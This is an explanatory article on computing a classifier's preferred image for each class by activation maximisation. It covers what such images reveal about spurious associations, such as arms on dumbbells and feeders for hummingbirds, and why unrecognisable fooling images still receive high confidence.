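# What a classifier's preferred image of each class reveals, and where it misleads

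## What a class image is and how it is computed

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "ostrich" or "bell pepper". A class image is an artificial picture computed from a trained classifier by searching, usually under some constraint, for the input that gives one class the highest possible score. The search needs only the network, with no photographs of the class, which is why researchers have treated the result as a view of what the network learned about the label. The technique dates from 2009, was first applied to large photograph classifiers in 2013 and is still used. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), for instance, applies it to networks for pathology images.

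### Scores, probabilities and gradients

A colour picture enters the network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the products and passes the results through many more layers of the same kind. The last layer produces one raw number for each class, called the class score or logit. We write S_c(I) for the score of class c on image I. A classifier for the usual version of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research, produces 1,000 scores for each image.

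Scores can take any size, including negative values. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + … + exp(S_1000))

The probability of a class therefore goes up when its own score rises, and also when the other scores fall.

The gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels lists how fast the score would change if each pixel value went up slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the network. Changing every pixel by a small amount proportional to its entry in the gradient raises the score a little. Repeating this is activation maximisation, which means changing an input step by step to increase the value of a chosen unit in a fixed network. A unit is any single number the network computes, and for a class image it is the class score.

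A class image is easy to confuse with a saliency map, which concerns a single photograph. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed both from the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. For the saliency map, they took the gradient once, at the photograph, and marked the pixels where a small change would move the score most. This shows roughly where an object, such as a dog, is in the photograph. For the class image, they used no photograph and followed the gradient through many steps.

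A class can also be represented by the training photographs that score highest for it. These are real and easy to collect, but they can be hard to interpret. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where nobody can tell from the picture whether the bird or the branch caused the response. The nine highest-scoring photographs, a common choice, may also all show just one of several kinds of picture that the unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that optimisation helps here because it separates what causes a response from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. If the branch alone is enough, the optimised image need not include a bird. They also acknowledge that photographs can show the whole range from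 weak to strong responses, whereas optimisation usually produces one extreme case.

### From hidden units to named classes

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a particular angle. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wanted to find the equivalent for units deep inside an artificial network. They first considered collecting the existing images that activate a unit most, but they would have had to decide how many to keep and how to combine them. Instead, they searched all possible inputs of a fixed overall magnitude for the one that maximised the unit's activation. They fixed the magnitude because doubling the contrast of an input doubles a simple unit's response, so without a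 limit there would be no maximum.

Their networks were small and were trained without labels, some on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and others on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural photographs. For each unit, they started the search from nine different images of random noise. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the response of a unit three layers up could easily have had many separate peaks. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, the search no longer settled on a single pattern. They suspected that the method had worked so well only because the data were simple.

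Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, used the method on a unit that responded to faces. They presented the computed image alongside the 48 test pictures that produced the strongest responses, and took both as confirmation that the unit had learned to detect faces. Because the network was trained without labels, they needed a separate set of labeled pictures to find the face unit.

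Simonyan and colleagues avoided that difficulty by using a classifier trained on labelled images, so they knew in advance which output stood for "ostrich". Their network was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Its top-ranked class was wrong for 39.7% of the validation photographs, and the correct class was not in its top five for 17.7%. These error rates were slightly lower than those of the single network they had modelled it on.

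### The objective and the search

For a class c, Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here ‖I‖² is the sum of the squares of all pixel values, and λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The second term is a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the search away from certain solutions, in this case images with extreme pixel values. Erhan and colleagues had fixed ‖I‖, whereas this penalty lets it vary but grows with it. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that the penalty amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve around the average. This is a very weak image prior because it includes nothing about edges or the tendency of neighbouring pixels to look alike. Later researchers added much stronger priors.

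The search goes as follows.

1. Take the trained network and hold all its weights fixed.
2. Start from an image in which every value is zero. The network had learned from photographs minus the average training image, so zero stands for that average.
3. Compute the class score and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Move the image a small step of size η uphill: I ← I + η(∇S_c(I) − 2λI). The gradient ∇S_c(I) pushes each pixel in the direction that raises the score, and the term −2λI pulls it back towards zero.
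5. Repeat until the objective stops improving or a set number of steps has passed. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, a recent study that covers newer network designs, always take 1,000 steps.
6. Add the average training image back in, so that the result has ordinary colours for display.

Training runs the same machinery the other way round, with the images fixed and the weights changing.

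The search ends at a local optimum, an image that no small change would improve, though a quite different image might score higher. The result therefore depends on the starting point. Searches that start from random noise often end in similar images, which can wrongly suggest that only one kind of image scores highly for the class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, started from blurry averages of photographs instead. They sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters by how the network represented them internally, averaged 15 photographs near the centre of each cluster, and ran the search from each average using the same class score. For "grocery store" they obtained rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For "bell pepper" they obtained a single red pepper on a white background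 and green peppers on the plant.

In that experiment, the network classified some of the "grocery store" images as "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" ranked second. This can happen because the search raises the score of one class without taking the other scores into account.

### Score or probability: an example with two pixels

Suppose a picture has just two pixels, I = (x, y), and the score is a weighted sum, S(I) = w₁x + w₂y. The objective is then w₁x + w₂y − λ(x² + y²). Its slope in the x direction is w₁ − 2λx, which is zero at x = w₁/(2λ). Similarly, y = w₂/(2λ). The best image is therefore w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the weights. The objective has only one peak, so the starting image doesn't affect the result, and λ changes only the contrast.

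Now let class A have weights (3, 1) and a rival class B have weights (3, 0), with λ = ½. Maximising A's score gives the image (3, 1), but the first pixel raises B's score as much as A's. With two classes, the probability of A depends only on the difference S_A − S_B, which here is y, the value of the second pixel. Maximising this difference under the same penalty gives the image (0, 1).

| What the search maximises | Image | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A |
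|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | (3, 1) | 10 | 9 | 73% |
| Score of A minus score of B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 73% |

The two images look nothing alike and A's score differs tenfold between them, but the classifier's confidence in A is the same for both. The first image shows what drives the output for A, while the second shows why the classifier chooses A over B. The first pixel is bright in the first image, but it does not distinguish A from B.

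Large networks show the same effect. According to the 2019 survey, an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, will probably also raise the score for "impala". Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, measured this overlap for beagles and English foxhounds, which their network often confused. They broke the network's internal response to beagle pictures into ten recurring visual components and computed how much each contributed to the two scores. Several of the components that mattered most for "beagle" also raised "English foxhound", so their contributions partly cancelled when one score was subtracted from the other. More of the components favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed less easily confused with it.

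In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) encountered this problem with sled dogs. They picked six small photograph crops to represent what supports "Alaskan Malamute" and fed them back to the network as one picture. The network gave "Alaskan Malamute" a probability of only 0.14, and "Eskimo dog" 0.37. When they chose crops that set the Malamute apart from the Siberian husky, the Malamute probability rose to 0.50. Neither of these studies computed class images, but shared evidence affects the probabilities in the same way.

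Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score rather than the probability because an optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, and they wanted the search to concentrate on the class in question. For example, add a third pixel and let A have weights (3, 1, 0) and B have (3, 0, 2). Maximising the probability of A follows the difference, (0, 1, −2). The strongest pixel is now the third, driven negative although A has no weight there, so the image mostly shows evidence against B.

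They also reported that maximising the probability gave visually less striking results. Olah and colleagues likewise got better-looking images from raw scores, but they suggest that the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through, which weakens this support for the raw score. The 2019 survey offers a plausible explanation, which is that the gradient of a probability contains the probability itself as a factor. If all 1,000 classes start out about equally probable, every step shrinks to roughly a thousandth of its size. The gradient of the logarithm of the probability lacks that factor, and Nguyen and colleagues found that maximising the logarithm worked well. The raw score is still a sound choice for the question being asked, but the claim that it gives better images is rather shaky. Most class images, including those of Zhu and Cangelosi, are nevertheless made by maximising the raw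 score.

### What the first images showed, and what people took from them

The class images of 2013 were recognisable but did not look like photographs. Simonyan and colleagues noted that each one captured several aspects of a class's appearance. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues pointed out the early images' unnatural colours and repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. They traced the repetition to the search, in which the gradient mixes two kinds of change, strengthening an ostrich already in the image and starting a new piece of ostrich elsewhere. The objective does not favour one complete bird over several fragments.

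A viewer who recognises an ostrich head in such a picture is naming a concept, a property that people can recognise and put a word to. The network works with features, and the two need not coincide. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an image. How furry an image looks is one such function, and so is a faint pattern of pixels that no person would notice. Training for accuracy favours whatever predicts the label, with no preference for ears or tails. (Some researchers also use "feature" for a component inside the network, an ambiguity that Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise. Here it always means a property of the input.)

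People have drawn two claims from class images. The first is that the image shows what the network associates with the label. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that their method visualises "the notion of the class". In the two-pixel classifier this is nearly true by construction, because the image is a copy of the weights. But even there, a strong pixel need not be associated with the label in the data. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) give a simple example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. The first input is the signal plus a disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1). Its class image would show both pixels at equal strength, one bright and one dark, although the second on its own carries no information about the class. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024)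 suggest in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that lighting and weather could act as such disturbances in photographs. The class image is therefore safer evidence of what the network uses than of what accompanies the label in the training pictures.

The second claim is that the image shows how the network treats ordinary photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) collects statements of this hope from earlier work, including one that such images help "answer what the network detects". For the two-pixel classifier, the second claim follows from the first because the same weights multiply every input. It may not hold for a deep network, because the gradient changes from one image to the next and the optimiser can finish far from anything a camera would produce, among inputs on which training never tested the network's responses.

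## Dumbbells drawn with arms: class images that expose a mistaken association

The best-known case of researchers learning something unexpected from a class image is in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (June 2015). They computed images for several classes of a photograph classifier. The images for "dumbbell" contained recognisable dumbbells, but with parts of a weightlifter's arm attached.

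Their search started from random noise and worked poorly until they also required the image to have statistics like those of natural pictures, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. This requirement favours smooth patches over speckle, but not arms over other smooth shapes, so the arms very probably came from the classifier.

Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell". They suggested that it might never have been shown one without an arm holding it. They thought images like these could help people correct such faults in training, but they reported no test on photographs.

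### From the picture to photographs

The images are good evidence that arm-like patterns raised the "dumbbell" score, at least in the artificial pictures that the search passed through. They don't show how much an arm matters in a photograph, because the search keeps anything that raises the score, even slightly.

A hypothetical classifier gives a picture some points for a dumbbell and some for an arm. It labels the picture "dumbbell" if the total is above 5, the score of the strongest rival class. Three versions of this classifier follow.

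| Points for a dumbbell | Points for an arm | Dumbbell alone | Arm alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8, accepted | 1, rejected | 9, accepted |
| 4 | 4 | 4, rejected | 4, rejected | 8, accepted |
| 8 | 6 | 8, accepted | 6, accepted | 14, accepted |

In every version, the highest-scoring picture contains both a dumbbell and an arm. But the classifier in the top row makes no mistakes, the one in the middle row misses dumbbells lying on the floor, and the one in the bottom row labels photographs of bare arms as dumbbells. We cannot tell from the Google images which of these the real network resembled.

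The class images give even less support to the guess about the training photographs, because a network could learn to use arms even if many of those photographs showed dumbbells on a rack. Anyone with access to the photographs could check the guess by looking through them.

To measure how an arm affects the classifier's dumbbell score, one would compare the scores for photographs of a dumbbell with an arm, a dumbbell alone and an arm alone. Ideally these would be edited versions of the same photograph, because photographs of dumbbells on racks and in hands also differ in lighting, background and the size of the dumbbell.

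Nguyen and colleagues describe a small test of this kind in their 2019 survey. They searched for images that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch", and found branches and trees with no bird. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and erased the bird in Photoshop. The network's caption still mentioned a bird.

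They found a similar clue in a video classifier. The videos they synthesised for an activity, such as a basketball game, looked like unrelated frames, which suggested that frame order didn't affect the network's output. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's top label mostly stayed the same.

### Checks on ImageNet photographs

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for spurious features in photographs from 232 ImageNet classes. These features tend to appear with an object but are not part of it, like the fingers in photographs of a "band aid". They used a robust classifier, meaning one trained on altered images so that small changes do not affect its answer. For each class, they picked the five units in the classifier's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score on average.

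Five paid online workers judged each unit. They saw the five photographs that produced the strongest response, heatmaps marking where the response came from in each, and photographs that an optimiser had altered to strengthen the response. The altered photographs are closely related to class images, and they helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered photograph showed that the unit responded to the wires.

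The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious.

Singla and Feizi then tested whether an ordinary classifier relied on these features. For each unit, they took the class's 65 training photographs that activated the unit most strongly and added mild noise to the region marked by the heatmap. They used noise instead of blacking out the region because the classifier had not been trained on images with black patches, so any fall in accuracy might have come from the patch itself.

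In one of the clearest results, the classifier recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks) in clean photographs. Noise on parts of the duck, such as its head, lowered this by at most 4.6%, whereas noise on spurious regions, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5%. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some part of the object. This criterion is fairly lenient, since it can compare the most damaging spurious region with the least important part of the object.

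The drake experiment is good evidence that the classifier relies on the surroundings when it recognises real ducks. But it doesn't show how the classifier would label an image of a pond with no duck on it.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the label when the object is absent. They looked for real photographs in which this happens.

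Their method of finding candidates is also closer to a class image. A class score is a weighted sum of the units in the second-to-last layer, plus a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues computed how these weighted contributions varied across the training photographs of a class. They used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. This allowed them to rewrite the class score as

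S_c(I) = α₁(I) + α₂(I) + … + α₂₀₄₈(I) + constant

where each α is the contribution of one direction. Starting from a plain grey image, they searched for a limited change that made a single α as large as possible. The result is a class image for one part of the class score. This has a practical advantage, because a minor association can show up without competing against the object itself. They needed a robust classifier for this step, since an ordinary one would have given them meaningless noise.

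A researcher looked at ten of these images for each of the 1,000 classes, along with matching training photographs and heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours overall. A second person then removed the cases they disagreed on, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

One of the images for "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder and no bird. Only 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one. So a network can associate an object with a class even when most of the training photographs of that class don't show the object, which is a reason to doubt Google's guess that the network was never trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm.

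To confirm the association, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the nine million photographs in another collection, OpenImages, by the α for the feeder. They went through the 625 top-ranked photographs that the robust classifier labelled "hummingbird". Of these, 77 contained no hummingbird, yet three ordinary classifiers gave them the same label. Many of the 77 showed red flowers, traces of which had also appeared in the computed image. OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so they added some from the photo site Flickr. A couple of the pictures show a bee on the feeder, and all four classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the ImageNet classes. Similarly, the classifiers labelled graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus plants as "koala".

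These photographs prove that a feeder can be enough, but we can't use them to estimate how often it is, because the researchers kept only photographs that the classifiers got wrong. Spurious ImageNet, the test set they later built, has the same problem. It contains 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, and each photograph was kept only if at least two of the four classifiers mislabeled it.

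Results for classifiers that played no part in the selection are therefore more informative. Neuhaus and colleagues measured how likely a classifier is to give a genuine photograph of a class a higher probability for that class than a photograph showing only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignored the feature should reach 1, and guessing would give 0.5. VOLO-D5, which is 87.1% accurate on ImageNet, averaged 0.882. ViT-B averaged 0.850 when trained on the usual ImageNet, and 0.917 when first trained on a larger version in which bird feeders and some of the other features are separate classes. So the problem is widespread, though much milder in these classifiers than in the robust one, which averaged 0.630.

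They also tried removing the positive contribution of the spurious α's from the class scores. This raised the robust classifier's average from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost accuracy probably came from photographs that a classifier can get right only from the surroundings. In test photographs for "puck" and "balance beam", for example, the object is often outside the cropped picture. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi similarly found that in 15 classes with very strong spurious cues, the objects are less centred and take up much less of the picture.

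The 2023 supplement to *Spurious Features Everywhere* lists "dumbbell" among the 100 classes in the test set. The researchers must therefore have found 75 photographs without a dumbbell that at least two of their classifiers called "dumbbell". So Google's suspicion about this class was reasonable, although the class's inclusion doesn't show that the spurious feature is an arm.

According to the same supplement, Singla and Feizi's method had found no spurious feature for "dumbbell" or "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues examined the five units that this method selects for "hummingbird" and found that they responded to much the same kind of picture, and that none responded to the feeder. The results of such a search clearly depend on how it divides up the class score, so finding no spurious features is weak evidence that a class has none.

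### Searching with an image generator

More recent methods search for class biases with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a realistic picture matching a text prompt. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the prompt rather than the pixels until the classifier gives the generated pictures a high probability for the chosen class. The adjusted part of the prompt is a list of numbers that need not match any real word. The method uses new noise at every step so that the final prompt produces many suitable pictures instead of one.

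The search for images preferred by CaffeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, produced flowers for "bee", the US flag for "flagpole", and dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled". Google's dumbbell images contained dumbbells as well as arms, but these images lacked the object itself. This suggests that the surroundings alone may be enough for the label, at least in generated pictures.

An earlier generator-based method by Nguyen and others drew bees for "bee". Pennisi and colleagues argue that this can hide a bias, because that generator could draw only the kinds of picture it had been trained on. This is plausible, but the two results are also compatible, since a classifier may well give high scores to both bees and flowers, and each method finds only some of the high-scoring pictures.

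Pennisi and colleagues checked their method mainly against the human labels of Salient ImageNet. They chose 90 classes and generated ten pictures for each class's five most important units. They then used segmentation software, which outlines a named object in a picture, to measure how much of each picture the object filled. If the object filled too little, they counted the unit as spurious.

For animals and other animate classes in which the workers had judged all five units spurious, or none of them, the two methods agreed more than 80% of the time. For classes in which the workers had judged only some units spurious, agreement fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance. Pennisi and colleagues blame the quality of the human labels. They may be right, but the result is rather worrying, because these mixed classes are the ones where a method has to tell one unit from another.

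They also asked 100 computer science students to rate how closely the generated pictures resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. The average rating was 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for optimiser-altered photographs of the kind used in Salient ImageNet. Neither check tested the classifier on photographs of flowers without bees. The method can also be unstable, since some starting points lead to unclear pictures.

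*DiG IN* (Augustin, 2024) also examined single units with a diffusion model, and linked one labelled spurious for "fiddler crab" to sand.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words, so that the prompt can be read as an explanation. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …". The diffusion model draws a picture from the completed sentence, the classifier scores it, and the optimiser adjusts an extra input that steers the language model's choice of words. A chatbot then describes 50 of the pictures that the classifier assigns to the class, and uses the descriptions to write a report on possible biases.

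One of their tests used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The search returned eight words, none of them the name of a bird. They were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for the waterbird class, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for the landbird class.

Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words from the search, which had involved no photographs, to sort the training photographs into groups such as waterbirds on land. They did the sorting with CLIP, a model that can measure how well a text matches an image. Then they retrained the classifier with extra weight on the groups it handled worst. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% after ordinary training to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.0%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which few of the blond people are men, accuracy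 on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 91.3%. The same kind of retraining with the correct group labels gave worst-group accuracies of 89.9% on the bird photographs and 90.0% on CelebA.

This is the best evidence for either diffusion method because it involves real photographs and a measurable improvement. However, researchers already knew about both biases, and the one in Waterbirds was built in deliberately. The experiment shows that DEXTER can recover a known association, which is easier to verify than a new one.

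Carnemolla and colleagues checked the written reports on 30 ImageNet classes. For each class, they generated 100 pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a picture of a snorkel mask", and 100 more from a prompt that added cues from the report, such as "young individuals and sharks". With the cues, the share of pictures that the classifier assigned to "snorkel" rose from 41% to 94%, and the average share across all 30 classes rose from 64.73% to 81.06%. The share rose for 20 classes and stayed at 100% for seven. It fell for three, most clearly for "rifle", where cues such as dark clothing and sunglasses lowered it from 85% to 68%.

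I would not read too much into these gains, because extra words can also help the generator draw the object. Images generated from "a picture of a puck" never received the right label, but mentioning ice hockey makes it much clearer which kind of puck is meant. The cues for "miniskirt", the class that improved most, were "women wearing miniskirts", which names the object again. A fairer test would show the cue without the object, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with their feeders, and would use photographs.

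Even so, a class image can reveal a mistaken association without a single photograph in which the feature appears alone. Researchers need such photographs only afterwards, when they know what to look for. Measuring accuracy on a test set doesn't help much to find these associations, because the test photographs tend to contain the same feeders and flowers as the training photographs, and the classifier gets those right. Singla and Feizi point out that most earlier work required people to list the suspected features first, and few people would have thought of listing graffiti for freight cars.

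## Unrecognisable images that a classifier labels with near certainty

People can see the dumbbells in Google's dumbbell images, but networks also assign many images that people cannot recognise to a class with high confidence. Confidence here means the softmax probability of the class. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) called these fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their searches would produce recognisable images instead.

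### Three searches, three kinds of image

Most of their experiments used AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier whose top-ranked class was wrong for 42.6% of the validation photographs. They searched for high-confidence images in three ways. Two used evolution, which needs only the network's output, not its gradient.

In the simpler kind of evolution, the images start as random noise. A program stores the best image so far for each of the 1,000 classes. It picks a stored image, changes some of its pixel values at random and runs the result through the network. The changed image replaces the stored one in any class where it gets a higher probability. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99%. To a person, these images look like television static.

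The other kind of evolution changes a small formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The formula is built from functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so it easily produces symmetry and repetition, and one change to it can alter the whole picture. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in these images was 88.11%. Its median confidence was 86.7% on the real photographs it classified correctly and 60.3% on all 50,000 validation photographs.

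Formulas of this kind can also draw recognisable things, so the unrecognisable images don't result from a method that can only produce abstract patterns. Users of the website Picbreeder had evolved recognisable pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's labels for these often matched the users' names for them.

The third search used gradient ascent, much as Simonyan and colleagues had, but maximised the probability instead of the raw score. It started from the average training image plus faint noise and continued until the confidence reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. A penalty on large pixel values made them more recognisable and lowered the average confidence slightly, to 98.6%. Stronger blurring made some clearer still, but the images for many classes then never reached 99% confidence.

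The low figure for evolved pixels depended on how long the search ran. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and got a median confidence of 25.89% with the original settings. When they tried about six times as many images per class, the median rose to 99.91%. The original figure was therefore low because random changes are a slow way to find the right static, not because AlexNet is resistant to it.

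Gupta and colleagues also tested two later designs. ViT-B/16, a transformer, reached a median confidence of 95.08% on evolved pixels with the original settings. ResNet-50 was harder to fool, with a median of 28.67% that rose to 79.51% with the longer search. The researchers then tried a simpler method. Starting from a black image, they changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time and kept each change only if it raised the probability of the class. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was 98.02% for ResNet-50 and 99.61% for ViT-B/16, and more than 96% of the pixels were still black.

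Vision models have become much better at handling other kinds of unfamiliar pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best ones now match or beat people on heavily distorted photographs. But a distorted photograph began as a picture of the object, and nobody adjusted it to raise a particular score, so we can't infer from this result how the same models would respond to optimised static.

### Stitching without a baseball

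The evolved patterns share some features with the classes they are assigned to. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons, and the one for "starfish" combines the orange of a starfish with the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues found similar resemblances with a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Patterns it labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and patterns it labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

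They argue that the search needs to produce only the features that set a class apart, not the rest of the object. Red stitches on white are rare outside pictures of baseballs, so they are strong evidence for the class even if nothing in the image is round. Closely related classes often had similar patterns. In one run, three kinds of lizard shared one pattern and three kinds of small fluffy dog shared another. A second run produced different patterns for the same animals, so each class has several sets of features that can produce the label.

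Many of the patterns repeat the same element. This could have been a by-product of the formulas, which easily produce repetition. To check, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. This slightly lowered the classifier's confidence in many images, so the extra copies had been adding to it. The early class images also had repeated parts, such as fox ears, but were made without any formula.

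Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than an object's overall structure. If overall structure mattered much, adding a second and third pair of ears should lower the confidence, because photographs don't show foxes with six ears. The inference is reasonable for these images, but removing the extra copies lowered the confidence only slightly, and they removed the copies by hand from selected examples. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much overall structure contributes when a whole fox is present.

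Dogs and cats were harder to imitate than other classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on ImageNet's unusually large number of dog and cat classes. The network may have learned these animals better because it was trained on so many of them. Or it may have been hard to find an image that scores high for one breed and low for all the similar ones, which a high softmax probability requires. The second explanation fits the overlap between beagles and foxhounds described earlier, and it would not apply to a search that maximises the raw score.

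### Other networks and retrained networks

An image that exploits a quirk of one network should not fool another. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the same ImageNet network from different random starting weights, evolved 1,000 patterns on each, and showed them to the other copy. On average, the other copy gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, which can't be luck with 1,000 possible classes. But both copies gave at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the labels matched for about a fifth of the images.

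A pattern therefore seems to combine something that many networks learn from the same photographs with adjustments that suit only the network used in the search. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the average output of three different networks, the images still reached 90% confidence for 231 classes.

They also added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class, with opposite results for digits and photographs.

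For digits, Nguyen et al. trained a new network with an eleventh class for fooling images, evolved new images that fooled it, added those to the eleventh class and repeated the process. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but the network's median confidence in newly evolved images was still 99.15%.

For ImageNet, the researchers trained a new network with 9,000 evolved patterns as a 1,001st class for fooling images, about seven times as many pictures as an ordinary class has. Images evolved to fool this network reached a median confidence of 11.7%, compared with 88.1% for the original. The researchers suspect that patterns drawn by formulas are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. Consistent with this, the new network put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images in the fooling class, although they were recognisable and it had never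 been trained on any like them. It had evidently learned the style of the formulas rather than what makes an image misleading.

A defence that recognises one style of fooling image may not stop a search that produces another. Gupta and colleagues also added a class for fooling images, using new fooling images of the matching kind for each of their three searches. This lowered the median for evolved pixels on ResNet-50 from 79.51% to 2.60%, but did little in the other cases. Evolved patterns still reached 60.05% on ResNet-50, slightly more than before, and the method that starts from a black image still reached more than 97% on all three networks.

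These results conflict less than they may seem to, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer. Their network still computed the same features from each image and could only weigh them differently. Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network, which took about ten days. The comparison doesn't show how well full retraining would hold up against the newer search.

### What a classifier never has to learn

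The main explanation that Nguyen and colleagues propose is that these classifiers are discriminative models. A discriminative model learns the probability of each class given an image. A generative model also learns how likely the image itself is. The two are connected by Bayes' rule:

P(class | image) = p(image | class) × P(class) / p(image)

Suppose a pattern appears in one of every 10²⁰ pictures of baseballs and one of every 10²³ pictures of golf balls. If these are the only two classes and they are equally common, the probability of "baseball" given the pattern is 99.9%, because it depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies, which is 1,000 to 1. A discriminative model can therefore be correct to assign 99.9% to "baseball", although the pattern would practically never occur in a photograph of either ball. A generative model would also provide p(image), which is tiny here and could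 serve as a warning.

Training a discriminative classifier creates boundaries between the photographs of different classes. These boundaries divide up all possible images, including those nothing like the training photographs. A class's region can therefore be much larger than the part its photographs occupy, and an image can lie deep inside that region but far from any of those photographs.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that finding unrecognisable images that a classifier labels confidently takes little searching when the images are small. They fed 10,000 images of random noise into a digit classifier. It gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the images, and its confidence in those cases averaged 92.8%. Nearly half of these false digits were 5s and none were 8s, so finding an image for one particular class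 takes more work.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% when all the values of almost any input are multiplied by a larger and larger number. ReLU networks are a very common type whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Once the multiplier is large enough, each class score changes along a straight line as the multiplier grows, so the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps growing.

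The two-pixel classifier from the first section behaves the same way. It gave the image (0, 1) a 73% probability of being A, and it gives (0, 10) a probability of 99.995%, although only the brightness has changed. Its confidence is high here because the image is far from the boundary, not because it resembles a typical A.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to pictures, because real pixels have a maximum brightness. But it does explain why rescaling the probabilities after training cannot solve the problem in general. They instead propose training the network to give low confidence on noise and on the nearby images where its confidence is highest. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses an older idea, adding an extra class, and designs that class so that its score is provably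 the highest far from the training data.

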